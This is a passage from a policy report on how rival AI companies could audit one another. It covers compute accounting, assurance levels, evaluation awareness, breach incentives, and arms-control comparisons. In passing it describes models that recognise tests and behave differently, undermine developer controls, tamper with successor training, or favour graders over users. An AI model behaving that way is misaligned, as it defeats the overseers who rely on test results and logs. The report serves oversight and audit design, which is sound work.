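Secure hardware is an alternative that adds much less overhead. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement about which software ran there. Song cites measurements showing that this protection reduced an Nvidia H100's output by 3% to 15%. The checker has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. In most industries the chip maker would be a reasonable neutral party, but Nvidia signed the Accord, so the other signatories would be relying on a company that is itself due to be audited.

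### Looking for undeclared work

Proofs about one model cannot show that no other model exists. Suppose company A has declared model M, and its auditor checks proofs for a million of M's answers without finding a fault. A may also have a more capable model, N, that only its own researchers use. The proofs would be the same whether or not N existed, because each one concerns a single answer from M.

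Financial auditors have a similar problem with debts that a company has left off its books, so they ask banks and suppliers what the company owes. For AI, the most useful independent record is one of computing power, since nobody can train or run a large model without it.

Compute accounting means tracking a company's use of computing power to check that it matches what the company has declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 40 million for declared training runs, 22 million for serving customers and 8 million for smaller experiments. That leaves 2 million chip-hours, or just under 3%, unexplained.

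Breakdowns and idle time could account for all 2 million unexplained chip-hours, but so could nearly 2,800 chips running all month. The auditor can rule out a large undeclared training run, but not a modest one. At a company ten times the size, the same percentage would leave room for a run on 28,000 chips. An agreement that limits training runs should therefore set the limit well above the amount of computing that an auditor may fail to account for. The auditor might then be able to conclude, in an example from Brundage and colleagues, that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold."

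The total can be accurate only if the auditor's list of hardware is complete. Purchase records, contracts with cloud providers and electricity use can help show whether it is. The auditor also has to know that each chip did the work the company recorded for it. Cryptography may eventually help with this. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use cryptographic proofs to confirm that chips were serving customers. The auditor could then concentrate on the chips without such proofs.

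Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists VeriLoRA, a system that proves individual steps of fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model. On models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each step took two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a one-month training run would take more than eighty years on the same hardware. An auditor would have to rely on proofs of a few randomly chosen steps.

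Brundage and colleagues accept that compute accounting is technically difficult and expect less thorough audits to rely on a company's figures without verifying them. METR, for example, used Anthropic's own data on computing power in its November assessment and did not set out to check whether the data were complete.

People who worked on a project can reveal it even if the company left it out of its records. A large training run involves engineers, managers and suppliers, any of whom may talk, and AI researchers often move between rival companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff to report undeclared work and, at the highest level of assurance, payments for doing so. These safeguards probably work better between companies than between states, which can punish disclosure far more severely. They will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer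 people will need to know about any one project.

If a company refuses to show its auditor something and gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This rule would be important in a shared agreement, because without it a company could pass its audit by refusing every request that might have caused it to fail.

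### What tests of a finished model miss

Some of the work that matters most to rivals happens before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment, or tamper with the training of its successor, months before any customer sees it.
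- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A test of the model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover all its uses of AI, or how its staff respond to a warning.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

A model's behaviour can also get worse during training. A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over what users had asked for. An auditor with access to several stages of training can see when such a tendency appears and which change may have caused it. This is hard to work out from the last stage alone, even if the problem is visible there.

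Tests of finished models are still useful. They are cheap and easy to repeat at several companies, and they cover the product the public will use. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a company is keeping a promise to control how it uses AI internally.

Internal use is harder to check because the auditor often has to confirm that something never happened. An example from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is the claim that no model has tried to undermine its developer's controls during internal use. Suppose a company's AI agents ran a million sessions in a month, and ten contained such an attempt. An auditor who read 10,000 sessions at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

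The auditor therefore needs software that searches every session, and has to test how reliably that software recognises an attempt. The auditor also needs complete logs. Engineers can build logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry leaves a trace. This method cannot recover a session that the company never recorded, so the auditor should compare the logs with other evidence, such as the computing power that the agents used.

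### Models that recognise a test

Even when a company has declared everything, test results can mislead an auditor if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is capable of deception and recognises tests could appear harmless to evaluators and then behave differently in use.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model behaved better as a result. But if a model suspects a test nearly every time, the auditor has very few results from cases where it did not, and so little basis for predicting how it will behave outside tests.

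An auditor can compare test results with records of real use, read the model's reasoning for signs that it is acting differently because it is being watched, and study its inner workings. Each requires more access than outside evaluators have usually had. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, found that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research lacked the time and access for rigorous tests. It also warned that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read.

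That warning gives rivals a reason to add another promise to their agreement, that none of them will give up readable reasoning for speed until auditors have some other way to detect what it would have shown. If one company made that change, its auditor would lose one of the best sources of evidence, and the others would be under pressure to follow.

### How long a result lasts

Suppose an auditor clears company A's model on 1 March, when the model cannot use the internet, and A gives it internet access on 20 March. The weights are the same, so any fingerprint of them still matches, but the auditor never examined what the model can do with internet access. Brundage and colleagues list other changes that can matter as much, such as a new data source or different instructions.

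They recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. The auditor in the example would have written that its conclusion applied only while the model had no internet access. B would then have known by 20 March to stop relying on the conclusion, provided that A or its auditor gave notice of the change.

Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors check some things more often than others. A company's decision-making process changes slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review. They propose automatic monitoring for filters, tools and settings, which can change on any day.

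Automatic monitoring can show that a system has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change invalidates the earlier audit result. Frontier AI companies adjust their systems too often for an auditor to repeat its work each time. The companies could agree in advance that some changes always invalidate a result, such as new weights, wider permissions or the removal of a safeguard. Smaller changes would still go unexamined between reviews, and many of them together could matter as much as a new model.

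### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and an auditor who has watched a company for three years may both write that they found no serious problem. To keep readers from giving the two reports equal weight, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state which of their four levels it reached. They call these AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor assumes | What it cannot detect |
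|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out; practice that differs from the documents; undeclared work; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing power; interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud |
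| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception, including compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Well-studied cryptography and methods of verification are sound | Entirely new forms of evasion; unknown flaws in that cryptography |

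They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. Frontier AI companies can afford audits at any of these levels. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture alone would pay for AAL-3 many times over.

Technology is a bigger obstacle than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. The evidence they want at AAL-3 includes a cryptographic record of how a company used its computing power, such as proof of training. Researchers have so far produced such proofs only for fine-tuning small models, so early 2027 now looks optimistic.

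### Which level rivals would need

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not deliberately deceiving it. Companies that distrust one another cannot assume this about a promise that a rival would profit from breaking. If company A promises to keep its training runs below a limit, an AAL-2 auditor might catch A exceeding the limit through carelessness, but would probably miss a run that A deliberately hid.

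AAL-3 is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to find such a run, and only if the compute accounting were good enough. But Brundage and colleagues think that a party who believed the company would take any chance to cut corners or deceive its auditors would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases and compare it to the verification of arms control treaties.

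American AI companies probably do not need to be that suspicious of one another. They operate under the same courts, hire from the same pool of researchers and are covered closely by the same journalists. A company with a secret training programme would have to hide it from all of them, and its investors and customers could sue if they found out. AAL-3 seems enough for most promises among these companies, though a company that expected a rival's hidden model to bring a decisive advantage might reasonably ask for more.

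The level needed can also vary between promises. If companies promise only to test their monitoring systems by a certain date, AAL-2 should be enough, because a company would gain little by cheating and the auditor could repeat the tests. A limit on the pace of development needs AAL-3 or higher because a company could gain a great deal by exceeding it. This complicates the plan to start with audits and add a slowdown later, since the audits that companies can start with are not strong enough to support the slowdown.

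METR's autumn work at Anthropic was close to AAL-2. It fell short of AAL-3 because Anthropic could decline individual requests, while an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything. Apollo Research's current four-month pilot at OpenAI is also nearest to AAL-2, and Transluce's shorter project there is nearer AAL-1. None of the announced programmes appears to include the continuous tracking of computing power that an auditor would need to find an undeclared training run.

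### Inspection without leaks

To confirm that a company has left nothing out, an auditor needs access to everything, including the company's most valuable secrets. As Apollo Research argues, an independent evaluator can read this material and report only its conclusion.

When one auditor works for several competitors, as METR does, its staff can reveal one company's confidential information to another just by asking questions. Suppose an evaluator learns at company A that a new training method produces deceptive models. At company B, she will naturally ask whether anyone has tried that method, and B's engineers may guess from her question that A has. But if she says nothing, B may repeat A's mistake.

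Apollo Research sees an advantage in evaluators who work with several developers, because they can build expertise that no single developer would need for its own products. But that expertise comes partly from what they learn inside each company, so as a shared auditor gains experience, it also holds more information that it could leak.

Companies preparing to merge often manage this with "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, along with company-issued devices and penalties for auditors who mishandle what they learn. They also want a waiting period before an auditor can join an AI company or an AI company's employee can become an auditor. Because methods in this field go out of date within months, even a short wait would protect many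 secrets.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep some test questions private, because a developer that saw them could prepare its model for the test. This is more important under a shared agreement, because if auditors used the same core tests at six companies, a leak at one could spoil the results at all six.

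Secure computing environments can protect both sides during a test. The company loads its model into a protected area of a chip and the auditor loads its questions, and neither can copy what the other has loaded. Anthropic and AISI have tried this on H100 chips with PySyft, a software framework from the nonprofit OpenMined, but according to Brundage and colleagues, they tested only small systems that were not in commercial use. The method does not apply to interviews and internal documents, from which an auditor learns most about how a company trains its models.

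Records of computing power need particular care, since a rival could use them to work out when a company's next model is likely to arrive. The auditor could keep the records inside the company and tell the other participants only whether the unexplained remainder was below an agreed size.

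## What happens if one company stops?

The companies that signed the Accord have not said what they would do if one of them stopped accepting audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page text as deliberately light-touch, and its reported terms include no penalty and no procedure for leaving. The other five would have to decide for themselves whether the company had really stopped, whether to punish it, and whether to continue without it.

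### Four ways to stop

Company A can stop in four ways, which differ mainly in how soon the others find out:

| What A does | Example | What the others learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws openly | Announces that it will accept no more audits | That A has left, and perhaps why | At once |
| Refuses one audit | Turns its auditor away from one new model | That a result is missing, but not what it would have been | Within days if the auditor may tell them; otherwise when no report appears |
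| Obstructs quietly | Answers late, cancels meetings, disputes what the rules cover | That A and its auditor disagree | After months, if at all |
| Breaches in secret | Passes its audits while running undeclared work | Nothing, until somebody detects it | Perhaps never |

A withdrawal does the other companies the least harm when it is announced, because they can stop waiting for their own auditors the same day. The terms of METR's spring pilot did not require anyone to announce a withdrawal.

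When a company turns its auditor away, the reason is hard to tell. The company may be dealing with a cyberattack, or it may have something to hide.

If A obstructs quietly, there may be no day on which it clearly broke its word. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three recent, similar disputes over companies' own safety rules. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's own framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also act alone for long periods. Two outside critics found no ambiguity in the text, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

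The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had also run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain benchmark. One week later, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark, on the grounds that the rule did not cover a model designed for coding.

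None of these companies was breaking a promise to an auditor or a rival. But a participant in a shared agreement could argue, as each of them could, that it had broken no rule. The participants therefore need someone who can rule on such disputes within weeks.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the four-company example with t = 4, each company did better by refusing audits because it chose only once. If the agreement runs for years, a company that breaches it also risks losing later earnings. In this version, each company earns 3 per quarter while all comply. A company that breaches in secret earns 4 per quarter until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, and every company earns 0 thereafter. Companies care less about later quarters, so each quarter counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

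Complying forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A breach that the others find after L quarters is worth 4(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ^L),

which means that δ^L must be at least 1/4.

The value of δ depends mostly on how long a company expects the race to last. If it expects a 10% chance each quarter that the race will be decided, its δ is about 0.9, ignoring ordinary interest.

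| Chance that the race ends in any quarter | δ | Longest delay in detection at which complying still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 27 quarters |
| 10% | 0.9 | 13 quarters |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 quarters |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 quarters |

At δ = 0.9 an auditor has more than three years to find a breach, which even a slow auditor might manage. At δ = 0.5 it has six months. METR's review of the research section in Anthropic's August risk report came out sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, and a delay like that would use up more than half of the six months. Some companies may already be closer to δ = 0.5. According to Axios, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon be able to develop the next generation of models with little real human control. A company that expects whoever reaches that point first to win permanently has little reason to care what its rivals do in 2029.

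The condition gets stricter if cheating earns more. If it earns 10 per quarter instead of 4, δ^L must be at least 0.7. The longest tolerable delay is then three quarters at δ = 0.9, and even one quarter is too long at δ = 0.5. The condition also gets stricter if cheating earns 4 but hidden work leaves the company far enough ahead to earn 1 per quarter after the collapse. In that case δ^L must be at least 1/3, and the longest tolerable delay is ten quarters at δ = 0.9 and one quarter at δ = 0.5.

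Open withdrawal looks much less tempting in this calculation. The others notice within a quarter, so L is at most 1, and a company does better by staying whenever δ is at least 1/4. Only a company that thought the race was almost over, or that valued the agreement at much less than 3, would leave openly. The same holds for refusing a single audit, if the auditor is allowed to tell the others promptly.

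### The cost of ending everything at the first violation

So far the others have punished a breach by abandoning the agreement for good. No threat is more severe, but auditors sometimes make mistakes, and a false alarm would also end the agreement. If they examine six companies every quarter, they complete 48 audits in two years. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each audit, the chance of no false alarms in two years is 0.99^48, or about 62%. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% per audit, that figure falls to about 9%, and the agreement would last just under a year on average even if nobody cheated.

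A rate of 5% is plausible for harder questions, such as whether a company kept to a limit on the pace of improvement. METR's estimates of that pace for Anthropic depended heavily on which models it counted. For simpler questions, such as whether a company tested its monitoring before a set date, 1% may be too pessimistic.

### Suspending the agreement and starting again

The threat of a temporary collapse can also keep companies honest, even if the collapse is not permanent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studied a cartel, a group of firms that hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it,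 they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

In the model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls. The firms have to go through with them, because if they ignored low prices, each could safely produce more than its share. The price wars must be long and frequent enough to cancel the profit a firm could make by cheating.

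Green and Porter's formula for the value of a cartel also works for audits. Let a be the chance that at least one of six companies suffers a false alarm in a given quarter, and let all of them suspend the agreement for k quarters after any alarm. With payoffs of 3 and 0, the agreement is worth

3 / (1 − δ + a(δ − δ^(k+1))).

The chance a is about 6% if each audit has a 1% false alarm rate, and about 26% if the rate is 5%. At δ = 0.9, the formula gives these values for an agreement in which everyone complies:

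| Response to an alarm | 1% false alarms per audit | 5% false alarms per audit |
|---|---|---|
| All suspend for two quarters, then resume | 27.3 | 20.6 |
| All end the agreement for good | 19.7 | 8.9 |

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 30 in either row. With a 5% false-alarm rate, companies that never forgive lose about 70% of that value, and companies that suspend the agreement for two quarters lose about 31%.

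A short suspension deters only breaches that auditors find quickly. With δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, a one-quarter suspension deters a breach found after six months, and a two-quarter suspension deters one found after a year. If the breach stays hidden for two years, the suspension must last six quarters, and if it stays hidden for three years, eighteen quarters. When companies expect the race to end soon (δ = 0.5), no temporary suspension is long enough to deter a breach that takes six months to find, so temporary suspensions work only if auditors are faster than that.

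In Green and Porter's model, firms cannot punish one suspect separately because they see only a common price. An auditor names the company it has found in breach, so the others can respond to that company alone. They could publish the finding, stop sharing warnings with the company, or ask large customers to buy elsewhere. These penalties are limited because a cheater gains most from its rivals' waiting. The rivals can take that gain away only if they stop waiting too, which ends the benefit for everyone.

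Companies may also find it hard to resume an auditing agreement after suspending it. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment that tested two theories of collusion, Green and Porter's and a competing one. Monitoring was a key factor in getting participants to collude. Both theories predict temporary price wars, but the participants' behaviour looked more like permanent ones. An auditing agreement should therefore state when a suspension ends, so that no company has to be the first to propose resuming.

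### Responding in steps

Participants can save the costliest penalty for the clearest and most serious breaches. One sequence would be:

| Step | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A company that wants to leave says so one quarter ahead and accepts audits until then | Sudden withdrawal |
| Re-inspection | A second team repeats the disputed check within a month | False alarms and disputes over the rules |
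| Suspension | The company stops the work in question until an auditor has tested a repair; rivals may relax matching promises for a fixed time | A confirmed breach |
| Expulsion | The others remove the company and decide whether to continue | Repeated or deliberate breaches |

A notice period works well when a company withdraws openly. If the other companies need a quarter to change their plans, a company that gives a quarter's notice gains no head start. A notice period does not help against a secret breach, because a company that is hiding work will not announce it.

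Re-inspection by a second team does the most to prevent false alarms. If each team has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in an average of one audit in 400. The chance of two years without a confirmed false alarm then rises from about 9% to about 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because two teams that read the same incomplete logs can make the same mistake. The second team may also miss a real breach that the first one found, so if the teams disagree, the other companies should investigate further rather than assume there was no breach.

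Each extra step takes time, during which the company may still be gaining from its breach. At δ = 0.5, a re-inspection that took a full quarter would use half the time available for detection. Participants could avoid this by having the company stop the disputed work as soon as the first team reports, and letting it restart if the second team disagrees.

The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Mascellino reported. They could adopt a sequence like this at one of those meetings. They would find it easier to agree before an incident, when none of them knows which company the rules will apply to first.

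### Who follows whom out

Whether one departure leads to others depends on how many audited rivals each company needs before it is willing to stay. In one group of six, the companies need 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. While all six take part, each has five audited rivals, so everyone is satisfied. Then the company that needs none leaves for reasons of its own:

| Companies still in | Audited rivals each one has | Next to leave |
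|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | The company that needs 5 |
| 4 | 3 | The company that needs 4 |
| 3 | 2 | The company that needs 3 |
| 2 | 1 | The company that needs 2 |
| 1 | 0 | The company that needs 1 |

If each company takes a quarter to notice and react, the agreement collapses after five quarters. It could collapse much sooner, because a company that expects this has no reason to wait for others to leave before it does.

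In a second group, the six companies need 5, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 audited rivals to stay. If one of the companies that need none leaves, the remaining five have four audited rivals each, so the company that needs five also leaves. The remaining four then have three audited rivals each, which is more than any of them needs, so no others leave. Even if the other company that needs none left later, the last three would still have two audited rivals each and would stay.

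The effect also depends on which company leaves. In the first group, if the company that needs five rivals leaves, nobody follows it, because the others need four at most. But if the company that would accept audits alone leaves, the whole agreement collapses. Anthropic described its pledge on evaluators as unilateral, so if the six signatories resemble the first group, Anthropic's departure would do more damage than a reluctant signatory's.

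Real companies would care which rivals left, not only how many. Losing a developer two years behind would hardly matter to the leaders, but losing one two weeks behind might be enough to end the agreement. The number of audited rivals a company needs to make staying worthwhile can also fall over time, for example if audits win it customers or cheaper insurance. A law that required audits would reduce that number to zero for every company.

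### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic has already withdrawn a major safety promise because of what its competitors might do. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy required certain safeguards for models of a given ability, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer committed it to pause if its competitors did not.

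Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, it had found its ability thresholds much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, federal policy had turned towards growth and competitiveness. Third, the safeguards needed at the highest levels might be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND considers its strictest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from the national security community.

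In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The old promise was never unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if they improve or if it has a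 clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal in an assurance game because full restraint and no restraint are both stable, and companies tend to stay where they start.

Three promises in the new policy depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
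- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise requires every relevant competitor to be careful, just as the company in the example needs all five rivals. It also requires strong evidence about those competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. A shared auditing agreement could supply that evidence.

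In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely saw the change as a broken promise, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Gallagher predicts that the rest of the industry will follow. Williams and Freund at first worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later became more positive, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow in practice. They also valued the new public risk reports.

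By the autumn, several rivals had accepted new scrutiny, so the change does not seem to have caused a general retreat from safety promises. Their pledges are weak evidence against the critics' prediction, though, because they followed a summer of alarming incidents and because agreeing to an audit is much easier than agreeing to pause.

One of Anthropic's reasons applies directly to audits. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Still, if one finding can force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason not to reach that finding. An agreement that ended at the first violation would put similar pressure on an auditor, who would know that a bad report could stop the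 audits at all six companies.

Anthropic's change also gave competitors no warning. The policy only requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced. Anthropic's list of past versions shows three more by 26 May. A competitor that had held back because of Anthropic's promise to pause would have learned of the change only after Anthropic was no longer bound by the promise. Companies need to be able to revise their rules because the technology changes so fast, but those in a shared agreement should give notice before relaxing them.

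### How inspections ended under New START

Nuclear arms control has a longer record of what happens after inspections stop. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries inspected each other's bases, exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons covered by the treaty.

Russia refused inspections under New START well before it openly suspended the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* describes the two American complaints. Russia had kept inspectors out by using an exemption for certain facilities, which the United States considered a misuse, and it had failed to reschedule a cancelled meeting of the treaty's commission within the required 45 days. Like the AI companies in Gallagher's examples, Russia had an argument about what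 the rules allowed.

In early 2023, the United States could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in the latest data exchange, one below the limit, so just two undeclared warheads would have put it over. American officials still thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of the year, and they saw no strategic imbalance.

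President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain* (2023) reports that six days later the Americans were still receiving notices under the treaty and waiting for Moscow to explain exactly what had stopped. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the US government came to understand that Russia would stop inspections, data exchanges and most notices, but would keep to the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches.

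The United States responded in steps. In June 2023 it halted Russian inspections on US territory and described its countermeasures as reversible, according to The Washington Times (2023). The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by the treaty. This response avoided a sudden collapse but did not bring the inspectors back.

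Uncertainty then grew slowly. Satellites could still check some of the treaty's limits with fairly high confidence, but warhead numbers were much harder to monitor without inspections, according to CISAC's *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*. Deep Cuts, an arms control project, expected each side's confidence in the other to decline over time. In January 2025 the US government assessed that Russia might have exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024. About two years earlier, it had considered Russia probably compliant. It had no proof in either case.

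In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), leaving no legally binding limits on either side's deployed strategic weapons. Late that September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement does not give inspectors access to missile bases.

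The numerical limits on nuclear arsenals seem to have held, at least roughly, for some time after inspections stopped. Limits agreed among AI companies would be less likely to hold without audits. The two nuclear powers could watch each other by satellite, and neither could transform its arsenal in a few months. AI companies have no equally good way to see one another's work from outside, and they can train a much more capable model between quarterly audits.

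### Does everyone lose equally?

In the simple model, a collapse harms every company equally from the day it happens, because each company's earnings fall from 3 per quarter to 0. Before then, the breach benefits A and harms its rivals. While A breaches in secret, it earns 4 per quarter, and each of its three rivals pays 2 per quarter for audits that bring it nothing. If the rivals find out after a year, A has earned 16 and each rival has lost 8, ignoring discounting. Each company would have earned 12 if all four had complied.

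The model also ignores companies' different starting positions. A leader with plenty of computing power may lose little when everyone stops waiting, because it can pull further ahead at full speed. But a close follower with more computing power may overtake the leader. A follower may also lose a mutual auditor's warnings about dangers that the leader met first.

The companies that disclosed the most cannot take the information back. The whole industry learned from METR's November assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the audits ended tomorrow, Google would still know this, while Anthropic would have no comparable finding about Google. A company that expects the agreement to collapse early therefore has a reason to disclose as little as it can, which makes the agreement less useful while it lasts. Participants could reduce this problem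 by releasing comparable findings about every company on the same day.

Accidents are the best argument that all the companies are harmed equally when one leaves the agreement. If careless development leads to a catastrophe, the company that left first suffers along with the rest. But the harm from lost time, secrets and customers is usually unequal.

Companies that would lose less if the agreement ended have more bargaining power. Suppose an agreement needs all four of its members, and company A gains 1 per quarter from it while the others gain 3 each. If A left, it would lose 1 per quarter and the others would lose 9 in total. A can therefore threaten to leave unless the others accept shorter audits or wider redactions, and each of them is better off giving in as long as the concession reduces its gain by less than 3.

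Russia tried something similar when it suspended New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, Putin said treaty activities would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid. Inspections never resumed on those terms, presumably because Washington thought they were not worth the concessions. AI companies would be more likely to give in to a smaller demand, such as shortening an audit by two weeks. After several such concessions, all six companies might still be in the agreement, but they would learn very little from their audits.

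### What survives a collapse

The repairs a company has made, such as closing a hole an auditor found in its monitoring, stay in place after the auditor leaves. Auditors keep the methods and experience they have gained, and any standards they have written can be used in a later agreement or law.

Companies are also likely to keep safeguards that are already running at a reasonable cost. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it gave up a burdensome promise about the future but kept the classifiers, access controls and security measures it had introduced in May 2025 to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. By then, its original policy had also influenced others. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say the frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws remained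 in place after Anthropic changed its policy.

Some audits might continue without an agreement. In the earlier example where even a single audit does some good, a company that keeps auditing alone loses 0.75. It would keep its auditor if customers, insurers or recruits rewarded it by more than that amount. The rewards have a good chance of exceeding the loss for embedded evaluators, but are unlikely to for a six-week wait before each release.

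If one company stopped taking part, the reassurance that companies get about their rivals would fade faster than the agreement's other benefits. An auditor's last report would still be accurate about the models it covered, but at the current pace of development those models would soon be out of date.

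## How have joint inspections fared in other industries?

Competing companies in several industries have accepted joint inspections, and some of these schemes have lasted for decades. American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, airlines share a safety audit, and clothing brands have jointly inspected their suppliers' factories in Bangladesh. Chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct but for years let each member judge its own performance. Members of illegal price-fixing cartels also found ways to check one another's figures, even though they distrusted one another.

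### Nuclear power

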